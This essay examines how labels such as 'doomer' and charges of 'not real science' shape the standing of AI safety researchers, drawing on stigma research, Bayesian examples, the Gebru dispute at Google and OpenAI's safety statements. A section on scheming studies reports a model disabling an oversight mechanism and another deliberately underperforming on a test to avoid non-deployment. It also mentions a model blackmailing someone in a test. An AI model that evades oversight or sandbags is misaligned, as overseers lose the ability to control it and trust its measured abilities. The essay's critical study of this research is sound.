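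Whether labelling has serious consequences depends on power. Link and Phelan imagine patients in a psychiatric programme who call some of the clinicians "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, avoid them and joke about them. The patients do everything that stigmatisers do, but the clinicians don't become a stigmatised group, because the patients control nothing the clinicians need. Safety staff who call the head of product an accelerationist, or say the ethics programme is ethics-washing, may be in the same position as the patients, but an executive who says "doomer" while setting the budget is not. If a junior engineer says it in a chat channel, the effect depends on whether the people who set the budget hold the same stereotype.

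Stigma also varies in severity. Safety researchers at frontier companies are generally well paid and can often find other work, so the stigma they face is far milder than that faced by people with schizophrenia. They mostly risk losing a say in certain decisions.

A label can keep people silent even when no one around them is hostile. Link and Phelan report that people who have been hospitalized for mental illness may expect rejection, and so act less confidently or avoid contact altogether. A safety researcher who has heard her chief executive mock doomers in an interview might likewise keep a worry to herself, even if nobody in her own meetings has ever used the word. This kind of silence is especially hard to document because unspoken warnings leave no record.

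### Turning the question on the questioner

The fullest description of the step in which the burden of proof moves comes from a study of a different label, "conspiracy theorist", in Husting and Orr's *Dangerous Machinery* (2007). It builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's observation that a listener can respond to what somebody said, or to the fact that she is the sort of person who would say it. The second response is a way of "going meta". If an official answers a question about a decision by calling the questioner a conspiracy theorist, the questioner has to defend her own good sense and the official no longer has to defend the decision.

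Husting and Orr read all 114 *New York Times* articles from 2000 to 2005 that had the phrase in the title or opening paragraph, along with examples from elsewhere. In one piece, a columnist mocked the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who had asked for an investigation into the refereeing of a single basketball playoff game. The columnist treated him as though he had claimed that everything about the playoffs was fixed in advance, and never addressed the refereeing. Other writers paired the phrase with words like "wingnut", or put a reasonable question beside an absurd one. A worry about hacking can be dismissed in a similar way if a listener groups it with the forecast of human extinction because "doomers" hold both.

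Some writers and speakers try to protect themselves from a label before anyone applies it. Husting and Orr found the words "conspiracy theorist, but" in 130 articles in major American newspapers between 2000 and 2005, compared with 84 in the previous 25 years, though not all of these were disclaimers like "I'm not a conspiracy theorist, but". The people in Salvaggio's policy meetings who apologise for sounding like sceptics are doing the same thing.

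Husting and Orr's evidence is weaker than their theory. They chose their articles as illustrations, not as a random sample, and the articles show how writers used the phrase but not whether readers believed the target less. Husting and Orr also accept that some claims called conspiracy theories are false.

Similar moves turn up in arguments about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers have said about AI risk into chains of reasoning. One speaker attributed talk of existential risk to male status anxiety, another compared it to the birth of a new religion, and two traced the fear to fiction and culture. None of this bears on what an AI system will do. Worried people also make claims about their opponents' psychology, and six speakers in the same collection argued that complacency and denial delay AI safety. That may be true, but calling a person's doubts denial doesn't answer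 any good reasons she has for them.

The philosopher Steve Clarke made a serious argument for going meta. He held that intellectuals may dismiss conspiracy theories without examining each one, because the people who propose them tend to go on believing them whatever the evidence. Husting and Orr reply that he based this generalisation on a single book, which argued that Elvis Presley was alive. This shows that Clarke had poor evidence, but not that such generalisations are always wrong. Nobody has time to investigate every claim, and a listener who knows that a certain kind of source is usually mistaken should take that into account. Whether a manager may do the same with doomers depends on how often doomers are right.

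### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A manager decides when to release new versions of a product. He thinks 5% of releases have a serious flaw, and he delays any release he thinks has more than a 20% chance of one. This threshold means he considers shipping a flawed version four times as bad as delaying a sound one.

A safety researcher warns him about 80% of flawed releases and 10% of sound ones. Today she gives a warning. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, divides the share of releases that are flawed and draw a warning by the share that draw a warning at all:

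(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

So he delays the release. Now suppose that somebody has told him she is a doomer, and he has come to think that she warns about 90% of flawed releases and 60% of sound ones:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 7%

He ships it. He thinks she misses fewer flaws than before, but a warning from someone who warns about most releases tells him little. Here is how the two beliefs compare over a thousand releases, 50 of them flawed.

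| | She warns about 80% of flawed and 10% of sound releases | She warns about 90% of flawed and 60% of sound releases |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about flawed releases | 40 | 45 |
| Warnings about sound releases | 95 | 570 |
| Chance of a flaw after a warning | 30% | 7% |
| What the manager does | Delays | Ships |

The psychologists Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, explain why the source of an argument belongs in this calculation. The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The researcher's warning has a ratio of 8 before the label and 1.5 after it, and the manager needs 4.75 to get from 5% to 20%. He would ship even if he thought she caught 90% of flaws and raised a false alarm on only 19% of sound releases. The label can therefore change his decision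 just by convincing him that she raises a false alarm on about one sound release in five instead of one in ten.

If the manager's new belief about her is true, he is right to discount her warning. Delaying every release she warned about would hold up 570 sound versions to stop 45 flawed ones, and he counts releasing a flawed version as only four times as bad as delaying a sound one. But if she still warns about 10% of sound releases, ignoring her lets through 40 flawed versions and avoids only 95 needless delays, which is worse by the same standard. The label did not change her, so he has to judge her warnings by her record.

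A manager can soon learn how often a researcher raises false alarms. Over 20 sound releases, the careful researcher would give about two warnings and the alarmist about 12. Learning how often a researcher catches flaws takes much longer, since only about one release in 20 has a flaw. Both figures also depend on somebody finding out afterwards which releases were sound, and a flaw that attackers exploit quietly may never be discovered. No researcher has a record of predicting a catastrophe that has never happened, so the manager has to judge her by how her warnings about smaller harms turned out.

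In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Fricker (2007) argues that a listener should match the credibility he gives a speaker to the evidence that she is telling the truth. Fricker accepts that listeners use stereotypes to judge credibility and that some stereotypes are reliable. She reserves the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice causes the listener to give a speaker too little credibility. A manager who doubts a researcher's warning about a flawed product because he was honestly misinformed about her record would therefore have made an innocent mistake, although the flawed product would still be released.

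Better evidence may not be enough to persuade the manager. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that she reports accurately, and that otherwise her reports are no better than a coin toss. If she tells him about a test that would prove the flaw beyond doubt, he would expect to hear such a report for 80% of flawed releases and 20% of sound ones, so his estimate that this release is flawed rises to only 17%. Hahn and colleagues show that, in general, a source whom the listener only partly trusts can move him only so far, however strong the evidence. No result she reports will make the manager delay unless he looks at the test himself or somebody he trusts repeats it.

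A claim can also make people trust the speaker less without any label. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) points out that if someone tells you the Earth is flat, you may become slightly more inclined to believe it, but you will also trust that person less. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money, which causes concern when it comes from a relative but looks like a scam when it comes from an acquaintance, because the request was so unlikely. A manager who finds the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd will likewise trust a researcher less as soon as she mentions it. If he then calls her a doomer, the word describes a loss of trust that has already happened. To find out whether the word itself has any effect, researchers would have to compare reactions to the same warning with and without it.

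### Telling a label from fair criticism

Many warnings deserve criticism, and a company that treated every objection to a warning as a smear would never release anything. Four questions help separate criticism from labelling.

A researcher can act on an objection that identifies a standard her work should meet. If someone says, "You tested a version without the safeguards that customers will get," she can run the test again with those safeguards. "That's science fiction" gives her no standard to work toward.

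Someone who rejects a warning as speculative should examine claims that the product is safe just as closely, including how long the testers looked for harm. A launch team will often argue that the tests found no serious harm. This can be a good argument, but according to Hahn and colleagues, its strength depends on how many chances the harm had to appear and how well the studies would have detected it. Fifty drug trials without side effects are therefore much stronger evidence than one. The wider debate has a similar imbalance. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that critics of the extinction argument have mostly written blog posts, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that hardly any scholarly publication develops their position rigorously. These critics may be right, but they can't fairly reject a warning because it hasn't appeared in a journal.

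One test of a standard of proof is whether the claimant could meet it in time. Nobody can produce a peer-reviewed study in the two weeks before a launch, and a critic who wants to see the disaster first is asking for proof that would come too late. When there is no quicker way to know, the manager can learn little from the lack of proof. He has to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of being wrong, which is what his 20% threshold was for.

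The last question is whether the objection addresses the claim or the person. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* addresses claims, since it analyses three arguments against the extinction forecast. But remarks about a person can be fair when listeners have to rely on her word. "She warned us about 12 of the last 20 releases, and all 12 were fine" is about the researcher, but it is relevant if true, and she can dispute it. "She's a doomer" gives the manager nothing to look up. People may be better at noticing this difference than the critics of labels assume, since participants in the experiment in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* were extremely sensitive to whether evidence was relevant.

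Even if an objection fails on all four counts, the warning can still be mistaken, because the questions test only the objection. Somebody still has to examine the model to check the warning.

### Signs that authority has moved

How colleagues talk about someone is a poor guide to that person's authority, because they can tease people whose judgement they follow and be polite to people they ignore. Link and Phelan mention other signs, such as organisation charts, who sits where in meetings and who defers to whom. In an AI company, the most telling sign is probably whether safety staff can delay or stop a release or only advise against it, and what happened the last time they tried. Counting delays can mislead, though. Fricker uses the example of a traffic warden, whose power to fine drivers influences where they park even on days when she fines nobody, but fades if she never fines anyone.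 A safety team that has delayed nothing may be so respected that product staff fix problems before it objects, or so weak that they don't bother. One way to tell is to ask whether product staff change their plans in advance.

Computing power is another sign, since safety researchers can't test or train large models without it. It helps to compare what the company promised the safety team with what the team received, and the team's share with the research staff's over the same months. If a big launch took computing power from everybody, labels probably had nothing to do with the safety team's shortfall.

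Reporting lines show who can overrule whom. A head of safety who reports to the chief executive, or can go directly to the board, is in a stronger position than one who reports to the executive in charge of launches. But moving safety staff into the product division could bring them closer to decisions, so judging their influence also requires a record of who won the arguments.

Permission to publish matters because publishing lets outsiders check a result and gives researchers a reputation that doesn't depend on their managers. Companies also hold back research for commercial reasons, so a rule delaying publication is strong evidence about the standing of safety staff only if it applies to unwelcome safety findings and not to everyone's papers.

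When looking for a label's effect, it helps to check several of these signs, because Link and Phelan warn that when people block one way of disadvantaging a group, another can easily replace it. A company could ban the word "doomer" and still leave the safety team off the list for launch meetings. The order of events also matters, since the jokes may begin only after the team has lost its resources.

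### When a label helps

The same label can raise the speaker's standing with people who share her worries. If they suspect that companies play down risks, they may think a colleague whom accelerationists call a doomer is honest because she is willing to annoy powerful people. When prejudice gives a speaker more credibility than she would otherwise have, Fricker calls it a credibility excess. This is usually an advantage, but Fricker describes a professor who asks a junior colleague for comments before a conference and gets weak ones because he admires her too much. Friends who admire a safety researcher may likewise be slow to tell her about a mistake in her test.

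Admiration also helps her little at work unless the people who admire her have a say in the decision. In a company whose chief executive fears a catastrophe, "doomer" may be close to a compliment. In another company, she might be invited to speak at conferences because of the label, while the company still goes ahead with the launch.

A reputation for optimism can make a warning more persuasive. Suppose the invented manager has another colleague, a known enthusiast who warns about only 30% of flawed releases and 1% of sound ones. He misses most flaws, but when he warns about a release, the manager's estimate of the chance that it is flawed rises from 5% to about 61%. A safety team that wants to delay a release may do better to convince him than to send its most worried member to the meeting.

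## Published texts: who is said to be doing real science

A remark about a colleague in a launch meeting is seldom recorded, but papers, company statements, leaked emails and social media posts preserve the words somebody used to put a claim inside or outside science. They also preserve the date and often the reply, so anyone can check whether the reasons are good. They don't show how colleagues treated the person who made the claim afterwards. Writers choose their words for an audience, and a company's lawyers may have chosen some of them.

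### Google's bar for publication

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper is about large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised a draft, which argued that training these models takes a great deal of energy, while the benefits go mostly to wealthy organisations. The draft also argued that the collections of text used for training are too large to check for racist and abusive material, that work on the models draws effort away from systems that might understand language, and that their fluent output easily fools people. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because one of its language models helped run its search engine.

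Managers told the Google authors to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. On 2 December Gebru announced that the company had forced her out. The next morning Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, emailed staff his account, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it "ignored too much relevant research", such as later work that made large models more efficient and recent methods for reducing their bias. He added that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review.

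Gebru had described the same events to an internal mailing list. She wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she started writing it. Then a meeting appeared in her calendar at about two hours' notice, and her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November. She asked what was wrong with it and who had said so. Her manager offered to read criticisms to her from a "privileged and confidential document" without telling her who wrote them. She sent a detailed response and was again told to retract the paper.

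Part of Dean's objection is fair, because it identifies missing research that the authors could have added. Bender told MIT Technology Review that she was open to more references. The draft already had 128 and cited some of the work on efficiency and bias, arguing that this work had not achieved enough. But the managers gave the authors no chance to revise. Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employees, wrote in a letter that leadership gave no written feedback, even though the final version was not due for more than a month (VentureBeat, 2020).

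Google may also have applied its standards selectively. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. The Walkout letter cited internal data to challenge the two-week rule. According to Vice, most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. Gebru's supporters compiled these figures, which don't show how often Google waived the rule for papers that criticised its products. The conference later published the paper, so it met one scientific standard.

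Published accounts differ on why Gebru lost her job. Dean wrote that she had threatened to leave unless Google named everyone it had consulted, and that he had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had never offered to resign. Google also reportedly objected to her email, which told colleagues that writing more documents about diversity was pointless. Any of these could have been the main reason.

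Dean called Gebru a respected researcher, not an unscientific one, and said he looked forward to her future papers. Many colleagues did not accept his judgement of this paper. About 1,600 Google employees signed the protest letter, and some outside researchers refused to review Google's papers. Gebru may have gained credibility with other researchers in the week she lost all her authority at Google.

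### LeCun, Gebru and lived experience

Gebru had been in another public dispute that June. A program that sharpened blurry photographs of faces was producing white-looking faces from pictures of Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She told him to listen to marginalised people and to scholars who study the subject.

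In *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, Tao and Varshney (2021) treated the exchange between Gebru and LeCun as boundary-work. They argued that a researcher can be an insider in one sense and an outsider in another. Gebru, a Black woman, knew discrimination from experience but belonged to a group with little power in machine learning, while LeCun was in the opposite position.

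Tao and Varshney also collected the names of 103,094 machine learning authors and used software to guess each author's sex and ethnicity. The average estimated probability of being male was 0.79 for authors who had never written about machine learning and society, and 0.73 for authors who had written about nothing else. Black and Hispanic authors also seemed more likely to work on social questions. The differences are modest, and names are a crude guide to ethnicity, as Tao and Varshney acknowledged. They predicted that mainstream researchers would either expel work on social questions from machine learning or expand the field to include knowledge from lived experience.

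They read Gebru's call to listen as an attempt at expansion, which seems right. Their reading of LeCun is less secure. His post made a causal claim that anyone with the software could test, and did not mention lived experience. Gebru's main point was also technical, since a system can do harm for reasons that better data won't fix, such as the purpose its makers give it. Both could be right about the faces and still disagree about how much the example explains about harm.

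Tao and Varshney go further beyond the text in discussing Gebru's departure from Google. They write that Dean and his colleague Megan Kacholia criticised the paper because they thought its decolonial perspective had displaced technical analysis. In his email to staff, Dean complained about missing technical research but didn't mention that perspective. Bender objected on Twitter to people who called such work "political" and "non-scientific", but Dean used neither word in his email. The managers may have thought the paper was political, but the email is not evidence that they did.

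In November 2025 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, attacked safety research much more plainly. Anthropic had reported that hackers used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign, and Senator Chris Murphy had called for urgent regulation. LeCun told Murphy on X that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him and using "dubious studies" to frighten everyone so that regulation would eliminate open-source models.

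This post gives a critic much less to work with than the one from 2020. LeCun could have backed up "dubious" with a useful objection, such as that Anthropic had published too little evidence for others to check, but he named no flaw in the study and went straight to motive. Listeners could discount his own remark by the same reasoning, because Meta had released many open models and stood to lose from the rules he feared. The alarm over Mythos a few months later makes the danger harder to dismiss as a scare story, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's report was sound.

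### "More theology than science"

The most developed version of the "not real science" charge came later the same month from the three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs with AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) began *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by saying that their critics accused them of helping to destroy the world, an accusation they had an obvious interest in rejecting.

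Barnett and colleagues were criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that today's training methods will produce AI systems with alien preferences, and that a system much more powerful than people will kill everyone while pursuing those preferences. They complained that the chapter making this case relies on a dialogue between fictional aliens and a story about a fictional company, and cites almost no experiments. They asked that the theory predict something about weaker systems that people could observe now, and said it would be unreasonable to demand proof that a hostile superintelligence exists.

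Yudkowsky and Soares cite real incidents in an online appendix, including a model that blackmailed someone in a test and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answered that blackmail and antisemitism are human vices, so the incidents fit a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones. The book also compares training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted from the pressure to survive and reproduce. Barnett and colleagues objected that evolution can only alter genes, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every connection in it and so gives trainers much finer control.

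They called the book's method "more theology than science". On their account, believing in a flat Earth is wrong but not theological, because it starts from observation. Theology builds long chains of abstract reasoning about ideal, all-powerful beings and ends with a day of judgement. They also warned readers against dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares simply as religious leaders.

The charge of unfalsifiability is in tension with another part of the essay, as it is with Sacks's claim that the doomers' predictions were wrong. Barnett and colleagues say that people rarely, if ever, catch chatbots plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict", which would make the theory testable. They try to resolve this by accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of reinterpreting the theory whenever new evidence arrives. Supporting that accusation, which is about how two people have argued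 over many years, would require listing their old predictions beside their later explanations, and the essay doesn't do this.

The replies came mostly from readers on forums where many people share Yudkowsky's worries. One reader, S.K., answered the essay passage by passage. S.K. pointed out that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so even a hostile one would have nothing to gain by trying. On that view, well-behaved chatbots are weak evidence about powerful systems, because a friendly system and a patient hostile one would act alike for now. S.K. also argued that Grok turned into "MechaHitler" after an employee told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that the same instruction would not turn an ordinary person into a Nazi.

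On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected to the argument about evolution. The reader said that trainers may adjust every connection, but they do so through a fairly simple rule for scoring answers, which would fit into a strand of DNA, so their control is coarser than it sounds. Another said that the founders should have answered the strongest version of the argument for doom, even if it came from somebody else. A third defended the founders' angry tone by pointing to Yudkowsky, who had reportedly said that people who expect artificial general intelligence to take more than 30 years are no smarter than a potted plant. Like "doomer", that remark dismisses people without giving listeners a reason they can check.

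The essay criticizes outsiders, so it is weak evidence of how a company treats its own safety staff, but it does suggest which of them a sympathetic executive would listen to. Barnett and colleagues accept that flattery by chatbots and cheating on tasks are real concerns because people have already seen them. A safety researcher who measured those faults would count as a scientist. If she also said that the same faults could be fatal in a more capable system, she would have to explain why to avoid sounding like a theologian.

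### Safety researchers against speculation

AI safety researchers were making a similar distinction long before Mechanize existed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out five technical problems behind accidents, which they defined as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley and wrote for other machine learning researchers.

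They explained the problems through an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase in its path because its objective doesn't mention vases. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. It might need to ask a person which objects to throw away, but be able to ask only occasionally. While learning, it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. For each problem they reviewed possible solutions and proposed experiments.

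In the introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues explain why they chose modest examples. Public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and they thought such scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Chris Olah made the point more strongly when he announced the paper on Google's research blog. He called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative" and said that researchers should ground their concerns in real machine learning work.

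This is expansion in Gieryn's sense, since it claimed accidents as a proper subject for machine learning. But they made the claim by distancing themselves from people who had worried about accidents earlier, without saying those people were wrong. They expected the same basic problems to become more important as systems improved, so the robot that blinds itself and the superintelligence with a bad goal differ mainly in how much damage they can do.

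The approach seems to have worked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit the 2016 paper with helping to set the field's early technical agenda. That influence may owe more to the quality of the paper's problems than to its remarks about speculation, and there is no way to test which mattered more. The distinction did not protect the paper's authors permanently. Dario Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, which David Sacks accused of fear-mongering in 2025.

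Even the word "concrete" can be challenged, because the robot was fictional. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to failures of real systems and looks for aspects of those failures that the 2016 categories leave out. People who study harms that have already happened can therefore find the 2016 paper speculative, much as its authors found talk of superintelligence speculative.

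### Which harms count as safety

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that safety researchers draw the boundaries of their field too narrowly. They argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Most safety researchers would probably agree if asked. In practice, the two philosophers argue, people in the field often reserve the term for work on catastrophes caused by future systems, or treat safety as a branch of engineering, and regard work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

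They distinguish the concept people think they use from the one that guides how they actually apply a word. This distinction is useful because the narrower concept can have an effect even if nobody uses an insult or intends to exclude anyone. The boundaries of a discipline influence what researchers read, whom they work with, and which experts governments invite. If officials want advice on "AI safety" and the organisers understand that to mean catastrophes, someone who studies biased hiring software won't get an invitation.

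On the broad definition, Gebru's paper is safety research because it warned about bias and pollution. A manager who defined safety as preventing catastrophes might classify it as "ethics" and give it to a different team with less say over releases. The philosophers want the two groups to work together more closely and want people to judge each project on its merits.

The weakness of their definition is that it depends on what a project aims to do. A technique meant to reduce harm can mostly make a product more attractive, as training on human ratings did for chatbots. A company could accept the broad definition, count much of its ordinary product work as "safety", and report record safety spending. The 2024 paper that popularised the term "safetywashing" among researchers made a related criticism of tests meant to measure safety.

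A broad definition also leaves open who should decide what. A specialist in biased hiring software may have no more insight than a product manager into whether a model will help someone attack a power station. The philosophers would presumably judge each expert by their knowledge of the harm in question, which is sensible, but someone still has to choose the experts.

### Talking apes and scheming machines

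In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticised studies of "scheming" in AI. A scheming system would secretly and strategically pursue goals that its makers don't want. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compared these studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

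Those attempts looked successful at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she saw a swan she signed "water bird". The gorilla Koko learned more than 1,000. But the researchers raised the animals like children, wrote down the most impressive moments, and rarely checked how much chance or imitation could explain. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to take his chimpanzee Nim to Africa as an interpreter, recorded every exchange and counted the signs. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of demands for an orange. After Terrace published his results, the funding disappeared.

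Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories, and language that credits models with thoughts and intentions. One study told a model to achieve a goal, such as improving public transport, "at all costs" because "Nothing else matters". The model then came across information that its developers wanted something else, and it sometimes disabled a mechanism for overseeing its behavior. In another study, a model did worse on a mathematics test when its prompt said it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right.

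It matters whether such results show that a model can scheme (capability) or that it tends to scheme without a push (propensity). Telling the model that nothing else matters is a strong push, rather like a trainer's hint to Nim. An experimenter could test its effect by removing that instruction from the prompt and counting how often the behaviour still occurs, or by giving the mathematics test with the same 50% threshold attached to something harmless.

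Most of this is fair by the four questions that help separate criticism from labelling. Researchers can act on it, because adding control conditions and stating in advance what would count as scheming are ordinary parts of an experiment. They can also act in time, because they don't have to wait for a disaster to rerun a test with a different prompt. The critics hold both sides to the same standard when they say that current methods don't support strong claims "either way", so a company claiming that its model never schemes would need the same controls.

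The comparison with apes does less well at addressing the claim rather than the person. Summerfield and colleagues attribute the failure of the ape studies partly to the researchers' hopes of fame, and mention that Koko's trainer called herself the gorilla's mother. Readers who remember only the comparison will picture safety researchers as besotted parents, and will probably assume that the scheming studies will collapse too. But apes' failure to learn grammar is no evidence about what a language model will do. The methodological points would be just as good without the comparison, though fewer people would have read them.

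Researchers who study scheming also have an answer to some of the criticism. An experiment with an artificial prompt can show that a behaviour is possible, which is worth knowing before models become more capable. A reader replying to the Mechanize essay complained that people ask for evidence and then dismiss each demonstration as a toy, when its purpose was to show that the behaviour was plausible. The paper on public transport and mathematics reported that models "demonstrate in-context scheming capabilities", which is a claim about capability. The criticism applies most to people who tell the public that models already want to deceive them.

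This criticism is unusually credible because of who is making it. Summerfield and colleagues work for a safety institute and say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously, including the possible risk to humanity's survival. Terrace was similarly persuasive because he had wanted Nim to succeed. But an executive who quoted the title in a meeting and left out the recommendations would be using a careful paper as a label.

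### OpenAI and the burden of proof

Companies can also call their own work scientific without insulting anybody. In June 2024, when current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". This didn't address the request, because an employee who thinks that managers have misread or hidden a test result needs permission to say so whether or not the company's approach is scientific. A scientific approach should also include outside criticism.

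In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it treats "safety as a science" and learns by releasing systems in stages, not just from theoretical principles. It said that it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, which would make it sensible to treat weaker systems with extra caution. Its example was GPT-2, a language model that it initially held back in 2019. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, with lessons to learn from each.

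Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected on X that OpenAI had published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was already the policy the company now claimed to have adopted later. He wrote that nothing about the release had assumed a sudden leap. The statement seemed to him to treat concerns as alarmist and to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted on them, which he called "a very dangerous mentality" for advanced systems.

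Brundage was defending his own past work, and OpenAI's statement does not literally say that only overwhelming evidence is enough. But his account of 2019 fits the public record, since OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 over about nine months. No disaster followed, which is compatible with both views. The danger may have been small all along, or the staged release may have been an easy way to find that out. A manager who cites GPT-2 as proof of needless alarm is counting the drawbacks of the delay but ignoring the value of what OpenAI learned from it.

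A change in the burden of proof could weaken safety staff more than a nickname does, because it would apply to every warning they give, including warnings from people nobody calls doomers. Finding out whether this happened at OpenAI would take records of real decisions that show what managers required before they delayed a release, because a published statement shows only how the company wanted outsiders to understand its policy.

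Brundage no longer had a say in those decisions because he had left OpenAI in October 2024, partly over limits on what he could publish. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, and moving its staff to other teams. The article also said that Sam Altman had rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, in 2023 for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

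### Research or advocacy

The economists on Brundage's team moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. About a year later, in September 2025, Tom Cunningham, one of the company's economics researchers, left. WIRED first reported his farewell message to colleagues, which eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* also describes. He wrote that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the team had also left, and that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on harm AI might do to the economy.

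The charge resembles that of ethics-washing, with economics in place of ethics. Both reflect badly on the employees who do the work, though Cunningham had been one of them.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution. Because it was putting AI into the world, he said, people expected it to take responsibility for the results and build solutions. This is a reasonable account of a company's duties, but it doesn't answer the complaint. A firm that wants to solve a problem it may be causing has even more reason to publish an honest measurement of the problem's size.

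The charge has grown stronger in retelling. Cunningham's quoted words describe a tension, while Landymore's headline, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, describes concealment. The evidence for concealment is unnamed sources' account of what the company preferred not to publish. Economists could test the charge by comparing the studies the team proposed or finished with those OpenAI released, and by checking whether unwelcome findings took longer to release, but only OpenAI has the full list of studies.

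## Insider testimony about "doomer" and "decel"

WIRED reported the message Tom Cunningham sent his colleagues, but remarks made inside AI companies are rarely so well documented. A few are supported by a transcript, a message that a reporter has seen or an on-the-record interview. Most rest only on the word of an insider, who may be anonymous, and some claims are a writer's inference from how people behaved. "Doomer" appears mainly in secondhand accounts and in writers' own narration. "Decel" is even rarer. Insiders in the best-known disputes describe several insults and accusations, but none reports a colleague using it.

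### OpenAI's Safety clan

*Gods and Demons*, a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, describes a group of OpenAI employees she calls the Safety clan. Many of them were early followers of effective altruism, which ranks problems by expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. An AI catastrophe ranks high even if unlikely, because extinction would also destroy everything future people might have achieved. Dario Amodei took the danger very seriously, and Hao writes that he and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic with him fundamentally disagreed with Sam Altman about it. She calls their departure from OpenAI "The Divorce".

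New people soon filled the gaps. Effective altruists and their donors put more than $100 million a year into AI safety research in 2021 and 2022, up from an average of less than $50 million a year over the previous seven years. Online forums encouraged followers to take jobs at the companies they thought most needed watching, and newcomers joined both Anthropic and OpenAI. Colleagues who knew this might have seen the new safety staff as members of an outside movement first and employees second. This is an inference, but it would help explain why people later blamed a movement for what happened at OpenAI.

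Hao writes that the safety community and its accelerationist opponents "became colloquially known as the Doomers and Boomers". She names nobody who used the words and doesn't say whether employees used them at work, so this is a reporter's narration. She then uses both words as names for factions, and they fit some people badly. By her account, Amodei wanted to speed up the development of AI while restricting its adoption. His fears put him among the Doomers, but "decel" would have described only his position on adoption.

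The Safety clan played a significant part in OpenAI's technical work. Research on scaling laws, code generation and training models on human feedback all began as safety projects, Hao writes, and together they brought the company its commercial success. Many Doomers felt that Altman was taking their work and using it against the values behind it. They had a lot of influence over what OpenAI could build but much less over how it used the results. Some people in their circle blamed the company's growing emphasis on making money for this, and that emphasis would have had the same effect even if nobody had used the label "Doomer".

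### Effective altruism loses its good name

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been effective altruism's most famous donor, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. The movement also faced growing allegations of sexual harassment and abuse. Hao writes that effective altruism quickly fell out of fashion in the tech industry and that many people dropped the name but kept their friendships, vocabulary and fear of existential risk.

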